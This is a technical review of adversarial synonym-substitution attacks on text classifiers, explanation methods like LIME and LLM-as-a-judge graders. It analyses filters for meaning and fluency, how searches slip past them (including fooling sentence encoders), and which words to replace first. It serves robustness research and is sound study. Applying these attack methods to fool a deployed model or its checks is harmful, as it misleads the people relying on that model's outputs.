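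A lenient check is the more likely explanation, because TextFooler's own part-of-speech filter also let "forces" become "vigour", replacing a verb with a word that is normally only a noun. Such leniency would have a practical reason, since words like "play" and "help" can be nouns or verbs and taggers sometimes confuse the two. Burger and colleagues built their search on TextAttack, which also contains TextFooler, but their 2023 paper does not specify how the check treats nouns and verbs. Anyone who reuses the code should inspect this setting first, since a paper can correctly report a part-of-speech check and still contain sentences with no verb.

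In "we can appreciative it anyway", an adjective replaces a verb. A tagging error could explain this, and so could a search that did not check parts of speech, but allowing nouns and verbs to replace each other could not.

### How the check affects coverage

The check directly removes bad substitutions. Of the seven replacements in the final headaches text, a check using fine-grained part-of-speech tags would reject "appears", "aiding" and "sides" and accept "agony", "strived" and "assuming". The seventh, "ai", has no obvious English tag. If the search tried no other replacements, coverage would fall from 14.6% to at most 8.3%.

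But if the check rejects every candidate for an influential word, the search would normally go on to replace other words, each of which may change the explanation less. It can then make several acceptable replacements instead of one bad one, which raises coverage.

The tennis text shows how much can depend on rejecting one word. Replacing "play" with "toy" in this 16-word text moved "tennis" from seventh place in the explanation to first and reduced the similarity of the two explanations to 28.9%. A second altered version also replaced "love", "helpful" and "fetching", but its similarity was only slightly lower, at 26.5%, so most of the change evidently came from "toy". If the part-of-speech check had rejected that word, the search might have used many more replacements without reaching the 30% threshold. Burger and colleagues treat a single replacement with a large effect as a sign of more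 serious instability than several with small effects. The principle is sound, but this example is weak support for it because replacing "play" with "toy" does not produce acceptable English.

A similar problem occurs in their 2023 paper. A classifier had flagged a tweet as hate speech, and the search changed "where they think" to "where they thinking". The word "thinking" already appeared earlier in the tweet, so LIME counted the two occurrences as one feature, which rose from fifth place to first. Coarse tags allow this edit, but fine tags would have rejected it.

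Filters also influence which words the search replaces. Burger and colleagues found in 2023 that the search often changed highly weighted words even when it was designed to prefer unimportant ones, and they attributed this to the strict constraints on text quality. The constraints probably have this effect because unimportant words often have no acceptable substitute. If no words are protected, a stricter filter can therefore lead the search to replace more of the words ranked highest in the explanation.

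The search takes the most time per word in short texts, which offer few positions to try. With DistilBERT as the target model, the 2023 search took 18.2 seconds per word on tweets and 9.1 on film reviews, even though a single run of LIME is faster on a short text. Burger and colleagues attribute the longer time on tweets to the extensive search for acceptable replacements. These times cover all the filters together, so the share due to the part-of-speech check is unknown.

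Average coverage can even fall when filters become stricter. On short film reviews, Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with a version with much stricter filters for meaning and grammar. The share of replaced words in successful attacks fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, but the success rate also fell, from 91.1% to 10.6%. The remaining successes probably came from texts in which one or two replacements were enough. To find out whether the same texts needed fewer edits, a tester has to compare only the texts on which both versions succeeded, because the two averages come from different sets of texts.

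Morris and colleagues also removed filters from the strict version one at a time. They did not remove a part-of-speech check, but removing the grammar checker, which catches many of the same errors, raised the attack's success rate by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points across five datasets. Removing the similarity requirement for word vectors raised it to between 52.9% and 87.1%. A part-of-speech check may also prevent few successful attacks when the other filters are strict. It could matter more in TextFooler's original set-up, where looser limits admit many more candidates. The experiment measured success rates, so it provides only indirect evidence about coverage.

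### Testing language-model judges

Recent work applies the same idea to the instructions given to language models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models used as automatic graders of summaries, dialogue, other responses and images stayed consistent after small edits to their instructions. One edit replaced five words with synonyms, another introduced typing errors, and a third added line breaks.

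To substitute synonyms, Choi and colleagues used a tagger to find verbs and adjectives, which they selected by their fine-grained Penn tags. They excluded protected words, such as the names of the grading criteria. They then instructed GPT-4o-mini to propose replacements that kept the part of speech and the meaning. As described, the procedure does not tag the text again after substitution, so it relies on the model to follow that instruction.

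Most of the published examples are good, such as "assess" for "evaluate" and "suggested" for "proposed". Coverage was also low, since five replacements change only 4% of the roughly 125 words in the instructions for grading summaries. Yet "follow these steps" became "adhere these steps", which is missing "to". Both verbs have the same part-of-speech tag, so tagging the text again would not have caught the error. A language model asked to find a suitable synonym made the same kind of mistake as "strived taking".

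In another set of instructions, "expert" became "specialist". The selection list contained no noun tags, so the tagger must have labelled "expert" an adjective, but "specialist" is usually a noun. "Consistent" also became "coherent", and "sophisticated" became "complex". These two replacements keep the word class, but coherence and complexity are among the qualities the judge has to grade in that task. The names of the criteria were protected, but related words still entered the instructions elsewhere, where they might affect the grading.

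Choi and colleagues measured consistency with a statistical model that estimates the underlying quality of each graded item. For each version of the instructions, they calculated how much the estimated quality varied among items with the same grade. They divided the standard deviation of these values by their mean and counted a result of up to 0.10 as acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini 0.60. No judge was acceptable on every criterion. But the score combines the original instructions with all three kinds of edit, so it does not show how much of the inconsistency came from synonyms rather than typing errors or line breaks.

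## Filtering for meaning and fluency

Any part-of-speech check allows "having headaches" to become "assuming headaches", so testers add filters that estimate whether a candidate substitution keeps the meaning and whether the altered text reads naturally. A person would judge both better, but a search can go through thousands of candidates, so programs have to do the judging.

### Four filters and their settings

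Four kinds of filter are common:

1. A word-vector filter keeps a candidate if the cosine between its vector and that of the original word is at least $\alpha$.
2. A sentence filter requires a sentence similarity of at least $\delta$. Most attacks compute it with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model from 2018.
3. A probability filter uses a language model to estimate how likely the candidate is after the words before it, and rejects a candidate that is much less likely than the original word.
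4. A grammar filter rejects a candidate that adds an error. The usual checker is LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of handwritten rules.

If $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the probabilities of the original word and the candidate, the probability filter accepts the candidate when

$$\log p(w)-\log p(c) < \lambda$$

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, used GPT-2 to filter substitutions and set $\lambda$ to 2.0. If the logarithms are natural, a candidate can be up to $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times less likely than the word it replaces. The filter penalises rare words as well as wrong ones, so it may reject "commend" as a replacement for "recommend" even though the meaning is right. It also scores only the new word, so it can miss the mistake in "strived taking", which becomes visible only at "taking".

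Thresholds vary widely between attacks. The settings below come mostly from a list by Chiang and Lee. TFAdjusted is the strict version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built.

| Attack | Minimum word-vector cosine | Minimum sentence similarity | Check on fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | none | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower | none |
| GeneticAttack | 0.75 | none | perplexity |
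| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | none |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | none |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | LanguageTool |

Morris gives TextFooler's minimum sentence similarity as 0.5 rather than 0.878, but both figures can describe the same setting. If similarity is one minus the angle between the sentence vectors in radians, a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians, which has a cosine of 0.878.

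Changing one word has little effect on the vector of a long text, so TextFooler encodes only a window of 15 words around each substitution. When Chiang and Lee encoded whole news items instead, the similarities were even higher. A threshold that rejects some substitutions in a tweet may therefore accept almost any substitution in a long review.

Some attacks can also let meaning drift because they compare each altered text with the previous version instead of the original. BAE, which takes its candidates from BERT, does this and requires a similarity of at least 0.936, or an angle of at most about 21 degrees. Three steps of that size in the same direction would add up to about 62 degrees and lower the similarity to the original to 0.47, even though each step met the threshold. Real steps rarely line up like this, but comparing each version with the original avoids the problem.

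### Why "knees" can become "hips"

In the rash description that Burger and Walter tested, "knees" became "hips" because the two words have similar vectors. A program learns word vectors from the contexts in which words occur. Knees and hips both ache, stiffen with age and sometimes need replacing, so the words appear in similar sentences. A high cosine similarity between two vectors means that the words are used in similar ways, which is true of synonyms but also of many words that name different things of the same kind.

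Counter-fitting does not push "knees" and "hips" apart, because it separates only words that dictionaries list as antonyms.

The other filters are unlikely to catch this substitution. The altered description shares 22 of its 23 words with the original, so its sentence similarity is bound to be high. "Hips" follows naturally from "on my back, elbows, and" and is a plural noun like "knees", so there is nothing for a language model or grammar checker to flag.

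Chiang and Lee reprint a news item about painkillers in which TextFooler made similar substitutions, changing "Arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia". The classifier sorted news by broad topic, and a reader would probably assign both versions to the same topic. In a symptom description, however, replacing one joint or disease with another may change the diagnosis. A tester who knows the task can exclude whole classes of words from substitution, such as body parts, diseases and numbers. Raising the cosine threshold is a poor replacement for these exclusions, because "knees" may well be closer to "hips" than many words are to their real synonyms.

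Chiang and Lee measured how well the cosine separates good substitutes from bad ones. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, they collected the synonyms in the right sense and several kinds of unsuitable words. They scored the separation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds on the cosine. A perfect filter scores 1, and they put a random one at 0.5.

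| Unsuitable words to be separated from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the original word | 0.433 |

The filter removes antonyms and unrelated words, but it hardly distinguishes "commend" from "urge" as a substitute for "recommend". It does worse than chance at separating synonyms from other forms of the same word, since "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changed endings over synonyms. The experiment had no separate category for words like "hips", which are related to the original without being synonyms or antonyms, and the high scores for random words do not apply to them.

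### Raising the thresholds to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues looked for thresholds that people would agree with. They first sorted the requirements for an altered text into four types, illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Meaning: "a winter's day" violates it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" violates it.
- Overlap, or closeness in spelling: a version full of misspellings and digits violates it.
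- Non-suspicion, the requirement that a reader should not notice any tampering: "Am I gonna compare thee" violates it, although the meaning and the grammar survive.

Which of these criteria matter depends on the purpose. Readers of a pirated document do not mind that someone has altered it, as long as they can follow it. A substitution that preserves meaning can also change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does so if a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

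Morris and colleagues tested whether texts altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack kept their meaning, stayed grammatical and looked unaltered. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 altered texts on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the required average of 4. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. When asked whether short film reviews were real or altered by a computer, people were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

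"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" set the word-vector threshold by asking people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Their answers led to a minimum cosine of 0.9. With that fixed, the paper collected new ratings of texts produced at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and settled on 0.98. The sentence encoder was based on BERT, so this threshold does not carry over to USE. TFAdjusted combines the two thresholds with LanguageTool and otherwise searches exactly as TextFooler does. All the attacks below targeted BERT.

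| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Texts with new errors, TextFooler | Attack success, TextFooler → TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Reviews on Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 26.7% | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 20.1% | 95.1% → 14.8% |

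(A second comparison in the same paper gives TextFooler 91.1% on short film reviews.) The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The ratings rose to about 4, though the Yelp reviews were just below that, and people now identified altered film reviews with only 58.8% accuracy. Under TextFooler's filters, the long reviews had far more new errors than the short ones, as one would expect if errors accumulate with the number of replacements.

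The fall in success is less surprising in light of individual examples. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. TextFooler also changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. Both new predictions are defensible for the altered texts.

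Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly chosen attack attempts on film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. TFAdjusted succeeded by replacing "clever bits" with "clever traits" in a mixed review, which BERT had been only 60.8% confident was negative. If that case is typical, attacks that pass strict filters tend to succeed on texts the model was already unsure about.

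The choice of filters can change which attack looks better. TextFooler had reported higher success than GeneticAttack, but this advantage came from its looser filters rather than a better search. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters, GeneticAttack's was slightly more successful, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's settings.

LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in the strict version's texts, but it had also been used to filter them. Chiang and Lee tested the tool on 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors, changing verb forms to make the sentences ungrammatical. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool detected 0.97 errors. They also found that most of TFAdjusted's substitutions on news were wrong forms of the original word. This happened because LanguageTool misses many such errors and strict cosine thresholds favor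 words with changed endings.

### When the filter makes the mistake

An attack can also fool the sentence encoder used as a filter. Morris calls an altered text a second-order adversarial example if it fools the filter, regardless of the target model's output. In one of his examples, the target model predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the first sentence becomes "Two women are standing down", the model correctly predicts a contradiction. USE gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with TextFooler's threshold would count this correct prediction as an error.

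To find out how often filters fail, Morris attacked them directly. His search replaced words with antonyms from WordNet and counted a success when

$$\mathrm{Sim}_s(d,d') \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge 3$$

where $r$ is the number of replacements. With three antonyms in a short text, the meaning has almost certainly changed, so a high similarity is the filter's error. One success turned "it may please those who love movies" into "it may displease those who hate movies" and "young" fans into "old" ones, at a similarity of 0.92. For comparison, he ran an ordinary attack with WordNet synonyms on classifiers, using the same filter. A good filter should let many synonym attacks through before it lets antonym attacks through. He plotted one success rate against the other as the threshold varied and used the area under the curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a measure of the filter's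 quality.

USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73 on nine combinations of dataset and target model. It scored higher than BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, on all nine, though in one case only by 0.383 to 0.382. Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given threshold. Morris takes this as a sign that most successful attacks in the literature may expose real errors of the target model.

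That inference is doubtful. Replacing a word with its antonym is only one way to change a text's meaning, and many words have no antonym, so the antonym attack reveals only some of the filter's errors. The synonym attack may also include many of these errors. Its candidates came from WordNet, and three quarters of the WordNet substitutions that Chiang and Lee examined in another attack had the wrong sense. No one checked whether the successful texts in Morris's comparison kept their meaning.

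A filter's accuracy on ordinary data is also a poor guide to how it performs in a search. Morris replaced 10% to 50% of the words in a set of sentences with either synonyms or antonyms. BERTScore distinguished the two kinds of replacement better than USE did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.710 against 0.635 (0.5 is chance), yet it was the worse filter in the attacks. A search looks for texts that pass the filter rather than sampling at random, so it finds the filter's errors. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging one or two changed words and USE at judging more. If so, BERTScore might suit tests that aim for very few replacements, but he did not test this separately.

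In their experiment with up to ten replacements per news item, Chiang and Lee also compared how USE scores different types of substitute. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word lowered it about as much as synonyms for the right sense. Changed word endings lowered it least. The scores for the different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good substitutes from bad. Other encoders behaved similarly, and most never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee recommend using encoders trained on small differences, such as DiffCSE, and testing every filter on deliberately bad texts before relying on it.

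This seems to conflict with the ratings above 4 that Morris and colleagues obtained at a threshold of 0.98. The two findings are compatible if a very high threshold mainly limits how much the text can change. It would then block most substitutions, good or bad, and the word-vector filter would do most of the selecting between them. When Morris and colleagues removed only the sentence filter, attack success rose to between 22.9% and 45.0%, a much smaller rise than when they removed the word-vector filter.

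### Loose filters, strict filters and failed searches

Loose filters let through substitutions that change a text's meaning, and the tester then counts the resulting changes in output as instability. Strict filters avoid this error but make most searches fail. A failed search is weak evidence of stability because it may have covered very few texts.

Under the strict filters, TextFooler's search ran BERT an average of 27 times per short film review. The reviews average 20 words, and ranking the words takes up to one run per word, so the search may have tried as few as seven altered versions of a typical review. Under the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's. Valid altered texts therefore existed for at least some of the reviews on which TextFooler's search failed.

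A small calculation shows how much a search can miss. Suppose that ten words in a text each have $m$ candidates that pass the filters. The number of possible altered texts is

$$(m+1)^{10}-1$$

A text with ten replaceable words and two candidates for each has 59,048 possible altered versions. A greedy search tries at most 20 of them, two at each word. If the filters leave one candidate for each of only two words, there are three possible altered texts, and the tester can check them all. That complete check proves stability only against those three texts. In both cases, a failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates passed the filters.

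The timing of the filter also matters. Burger and Walter check sentence similarity only after the search, so if the final text fails, the whole attempt fails, even though the search might have found an acceptable text by choosing a different candidate at an earlier step. A late check keeps bad texts out of the results but adds failures that provide no information about the explanation.

The strict result is still more useful than the loose one for claims of instability. If people confirm that the surviving texts keep their meaning, the share of surviving texts is a lower bound on the share of texts that have a damaging substitution. The loose result is not an upper bound, because that search may also have missed valid texts.

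### Language models as a source of substitutes

Better candidates would ease this dilemma because fewer would need to be filtered out. Word vectors and thesauruses are sources of candidates chosen without regard to the sentence. A language model can use the sentence as context, and researchers have applied this ability in increasingly ambitious ways.

The earliest method is masked-word prediction, in which a program hides one word and BERT predicts it from the words on both sides. The predictions tend to fit the grammar, but they may not match the hidden word's meaning. In "the film was ...", "dull" fits as well as "brilliant". Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.06 antonyms among BERT's top 30 predictions, and 0.09 when the input included the original word, whereas the counter-fitted vectors gave none. The predictions can also make the text less fluent, as when BAE changed patients who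 take "Bextra or Celebrex" into patients who take "cd or i".

Newer models can follow an instruction to preserve meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite whole test items with synonyms. Their prompt told the model to keep technical terms, and the model had to list its substitutions along with the new text. They ran 23 language models on the original and rewritten items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points. When the same Llama model rearranged the grammar of the sentences but kept the words, accuracy fell by only 1.64 points. So the loss comes mainly from the new words, not from machine rewriting as such.

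It is less certain that the new words kept the meaning. One item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong options "Expectancy-value" and "Goal-setting" became "Anticipation-benefit" and "Objective-establishing". Each replacement is a fair synonym word by word, but the original phrases are names of theories. The new item therefore tests whether a model can recognise a theory's name from synonyms, as well as whether it knows Maslow's theory by name. The rewriting replaced 5 of the 22 words in the question and 5 of the 7 in the answers, so coverage was higher in the answers, where the exact wording mattered most.

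Kostić and colleagues interpret the results as dependence on surface wording, but they report no human check of the rewritten items. Some of their figures fit the alternative explanation that many items became harder or lost their meaning. The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU hardly changed (Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.98), as expected if the items had become harder for all models. Larger models lost more accuracy, which is odd if the loss measures a lack of understanding but makes sense if they had learned more of the original terms. Part of this correlation arises simply because the smallest models scored near or below chance and had little accuracy to lose.

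On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, the rewriting had to leave the answer intact. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by only 3.38 points. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best. For a better test, a tester could use the list of substitutions to restore the technical terms, then run the models again and see how much of the loss remains.

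### Infilling inside the explainer

Language models can also replace the deletions that LIME makes internally. LIME's shortened copies are often broken English, such as "movie bad", and a classifier trained on normal sentences may react to them unpredictably. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the text freely. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so that the linear model cannot tell which change moved the prediction. The difficulty is easy to see in the formula. If two words always disappear together, their indicators $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal in every copy, and

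$$w_1z_1+w_2z_2=(w_1+w_2)\,z_1$$

The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, and any way of dividing it between the words fits equally well.

LIME-LLM fixes in advance which words stay and which become blanks. A language model fills the blanks and must copy all other words exactly. It produces 20 texts for each explanation, ten meant to keep the predicted label and ten meant to change it. The rest of the method works much as in LIME.

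Mihaila and colleagues compared the explanations for 50 texts from each of three datasets with the words that people had marked as decisive. Their score is the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
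| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's advantage over LLiMe supports the case for control, since both use fluent text. The comparison is less fair on hate speech, where LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably because of the language model's safety filters. The comparison with LIME is harder to interpret, because something other than text quality must account for part of the gap. If broken text only added noise, LIME's scores should approach 0.5, but they fall to 0.255. SHAP also removes words, yet it stays above 0.5 on all three datasets.

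Agreement with people also differs from stability, which Mihaila and colleagues did not test with altered inputs. An explanation can agree with people because it reflects which words the language model treats as important. LIME-LLM preferentially blanks out words that already seem important, and in half the texts the language model then looks for replacements that reverse the label. The choice of language model also affects the score, which fell on sentiment from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5.

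Fluent rewriting thus removes much of the damage that readers notice first, but it makes changes of meaning harder to detect, because a well-written sentence that makes a different claim doesn't alert a reader or raise perplexity the way "agony relievers" does. It is easier to prevent the model from changing words it wasn't asked to change. A tester can adopt LIME-LLM's rule without its explainer by choosing the position first, having a language model fill only that blank, and using a program to confirm that every other word is unchanged. The tester would still need to check the meaning, since "hips" is a fluent way to complete "on my back, elbows, and ..." whatever the original word was.

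## Which words to replace first

The filters determine which substitutes are acceptable at each position. The order in which the search visits the positions also matters, because the search stops when it reaches its goal or uses up its budget, usually leaving later words unchanged. Most searches start with the words that influence the prediction most. In a robustness test, this order keeps coverage low but loses some meaning. In a test of explanations, it can produce the change that the test is supposed to detect.

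### The leave-one-out score

The usual importance ranking comes from deleting one word at a time. If $f_y(d)$ is the probability that the target model gives to its predicted label $y$ for the text $d$, and $d\setminus w_i$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the score of that word is

$$I(w_i)=f_y(d)-f_y(d\setminus w_i)$$

For example, a model with two labels might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the review "This slow film wastes fine actors". The numbers in this example are invented.

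| Rank | Deleted word | Probability of "negative" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wastes | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 2 | slow | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 3 | actors | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 4 | film | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | This | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 6 | fine | 0.96 | −0.06 |

"Fine" suggests a positive review, so removing it makes the model more confident and gives the word a negative score. Ranking the words takes seven runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each of the six words.

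Some searches replace the word with a placeholder, which leaves the other words in their positions. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) does this and measures the change in the logit, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) also uses a placeholder, then attacks only a fixed share of the top-ranked words to preserve the meaning.

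TextFooler adds a bonus when the deletion itself flips the label. If $z$ is the new label, the score becomes, in the version that *BeamAttack* (2023) gives,

$$I(w_i)=f_y(d)-f_y(d\setminus w_i)+f_z(d\setminus w_i)-f_z(d)$$

Deleting "wastes" flips the label, so its score doubles to 0.92. This bonus can change the order of the words only when there are three or more labels, because with two, a deletion that flips the label always lowers the probability more than one that does not. *BufferSearch* (2023) prints the last two terms in reverse order, presumably by mistake. With two labels, the four terms would then cancel and "wastes" would score zero.

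The score underrates words whose meaning is repeated elsewhere in the text. In "a dull, tedious film", deleting either adjective leaves the other to convey the verdict, so both may score low. The score also measures the effect of deleting a word, whereas the test replaces it with a similar one. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) takes the substitutes into account by multiplying a word's attention score, a measure of how much weight a neural network gives it, by a score computed from its synonyms.

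### Fewer replacements, but in the words that matter

To flip the example's label, a search has to lower the probability of "negative" by more than 0.40. Suppose, for simplicity, that replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it and that the effects add up. Replacing "wastes" is then enough, which gives a coverage of 1/6, or 17%. A search that left "wastes" until last would have to replace "film", "actors" and "slow", which together lower the probability by 0.42, and coverage would be 50%. Under these assumptions, replacing the words with the largest effects first never takes more replacements than any other order.

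*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared replacing words in order of importance with replacing them in random order in attacks on BERT. On short film reviews, ranking by importance raised the success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% and lowered average coverage from 6.1% to 5.6%. On a second collection of review sentences, success rose from 32.1% to 36.5% and coverage fell from 6.4% to 5.9%. The differences in coverage look small because an attack counted as successful only if it replaced less than 10% of the words. The short reviews average 18 words, so a typical review allows one replacement (5.6%) but not two (11.1%). Coverage therefore had little room to fall, and the benefit appears mainly as a higher success rate.

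The drawback is that readers often rely on the same words as the model. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a search altered "a sometimes tedious film" in order of importance, changing "tedious" to "exasperating", then "film" to "flick", then "sometimes" to "occasionally". The last two substitutions are nearly exact, but the first is not, since a tedious film is boring and an exasperating one is annoying. A search that stopped after one replacement would have the lowest coverage and would make only the least accurate of the three substitutions.

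The same example shows how poorly a deletion score can predict the effect of a replacement. The model's confidence in "negative" fell by 0.01 after the first replacement, by 0.11 after the second and by 0.29 after the third, the reverse of the order expected from the ranking. However, this search chose substitutes to change the explanation rather than to lower confidence as much as possible.

### When the top words have no acceptable substitute

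An importance ranking keeps coverage low only if the top words have substitutes that pass the filters. In the invented example, each missing substitute has a large effect:

| Words with no acceptable substitute | Words the search has to replace | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | wastes | 17% |
| wastes | slow, actors, film | 50% |
| wastes, slow | The label cannot flip: the probability stays at 0.76 or above | none |

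Coverage triples when the first word can't be replaced, because the search has to replace several weak words to make up for one strong one. The test fails if the second word can't be replaced either.

Such gaps are probably common. By Chiang and Lee's strict count, at most 22% of the words that TextFooler replaced in news items had a right-sense synonym among their candidates. If every word has a chance $q$ of a usable candidate, independently of the others, the first usable word is on average at rank

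$$\frac{1}{q}=\frac{1}{0.22}\approx 4.5$$

and the chance that none of the top three is usable is $0.78^3$, or 47%. The true chance of finding a candidate is probably higher, but in a short text the fourth or fifth word may have hardly any influence on the prediction.

Loosening the filters would keep coverage low but let in worse substitutes, so two tests with the same coverage may damage their texts to very different degrees. Stop words rarely have synonyms, and *BeamAttack* removes them from the ranked list to keep the altered text readable and fluent.

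### Why explanation tests protect the top words

In an explanation test, ranking words by importance makes the search replace the explanation's top words first, and each word it replaces drops off LIME's list.

In 2023 Burger and colleagues measured similarity by rank-biased overlap, which compares the first words of both lists, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If $A_k$ is the share of words that the top $k$ places of the two lists have in common, the similarity is

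$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{\,k-1}A_k$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the more the top places count.

Suppose now that LIME works perfectly. The search replaces the word at rank $j$ with an exact synonym, the synonym takes over the same rank, and nothing else changes. The overlap $A_k$ is then 1 above rank $j$ and $(k-1)/k$ from there on, so that for long lists

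$$\mathrm{RBO}=1-(1-p)\sum_{k=j}^{\infty}\frac{p^{\,k-1}}{k}$$

With the settings that Burger and colleagues chose for their three kinds of text, this gives:

| Texts | $p$ | Protected words | Similarity if the top word is replaced | Similarity if the first unprotected word is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.75 | 5 | 54% | 97% |
| Symptom descriptions | 0.49 | 3 | 30% | 97% |
| Short texts labelled for gender bias | 0.32 | 2 | 18% | 97% |

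Replacing the top word lowers the similarity by 46 to 82 percentage points even when the explanation method is working correctly. Replacing the first unprotected word lowers it by 3 points. A test without protected words would therefore make a perfect method look severely unstable.

Two earlier tests started with the top words. Yang and colleagues ordered words by a leave-one-out score, setting each word to zero instead of deleting it. Leave-one-out was also one of the five explanation methods they tested, so in that case the search followed the same ranking it was meant to change. On short film reviews with BERT, one replacement changed the ranks of 89% of the words in leave-one-out explanations, and two more raised this only to 94%.

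Sinha and colleagues tested LIME, with 500 samples, and a gradient-based method. Their search, ExplainFooler, replaced up to half of the words, in decreasing order of leave-one-out importance. For each word, it took up to 50 candidates from the counter-fitted embedding and chose the one that moved the explanation furthest without changing the label. It measured this movement as either the distance between the two sets of weights or the shift in the centre of weight along the sentence.

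For comparison, Sinha and colleagues also picked candidates at random. These are the rank correlations between the old and new LIME explanations for film-review sentences with DistilBERT, where 1 means the same order:

| Coverage | Candidate that moves the weights furthest | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 30–40% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
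| 40–50% | 0.23 | 0.46 |

(The paper prints the same values a second time for a different measure, apparently a copying error. They fit the range of the other rank correlations better.)

In the first row, random candidates account for 0.21 of the 0.36 drop, so 58% of the change does not depend on which substitute the search chose. That share may come from replacing influential words at all, from LIME's random variation, or from both.

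Burger and colleagues argue that the set-up's 500 samples are far too few and make LIME look much less stable than it is. They also object that replacing top-ranked words naturally changes the explanation. The first objection is sound, since their measurements show that LIME varies most when it draws few samples.

Sinha and colleagues compare the weights position by position. "Exasperating" takes the position of "tedious" and does not count as a missing word, which avoids the large automatic losses in the table for rank-biased overlap. But if "exasperating" is stronger or weaker evidence of a negative review than "tedious", a correct explanation has to give it a different weight, and the other words may gain or lose influence as a result.

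Replacing influential words also pushes the prediction towards another label. With DistilBERT, average confidence in the right label fell from 0.97 for the original sentences to 0.82 after four replacements. In the "tedious" example, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. The label stayed the same, as the test requires, but the explanation may well have to change when the model becomes almost undecided.

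### How XAIFooler orders the rest

XAIFooler, the main search in the 2023 paper by Burger and colleagues, keeps the importance ranking and takes the top of the explanation out of it:

1. It runs LIME on the original text and protects the $k$ words with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.
2. It sets aside the stop words.
3. It deletes each remaining word in turn and sorts these words by how much the prediction changes, with the largest change first.
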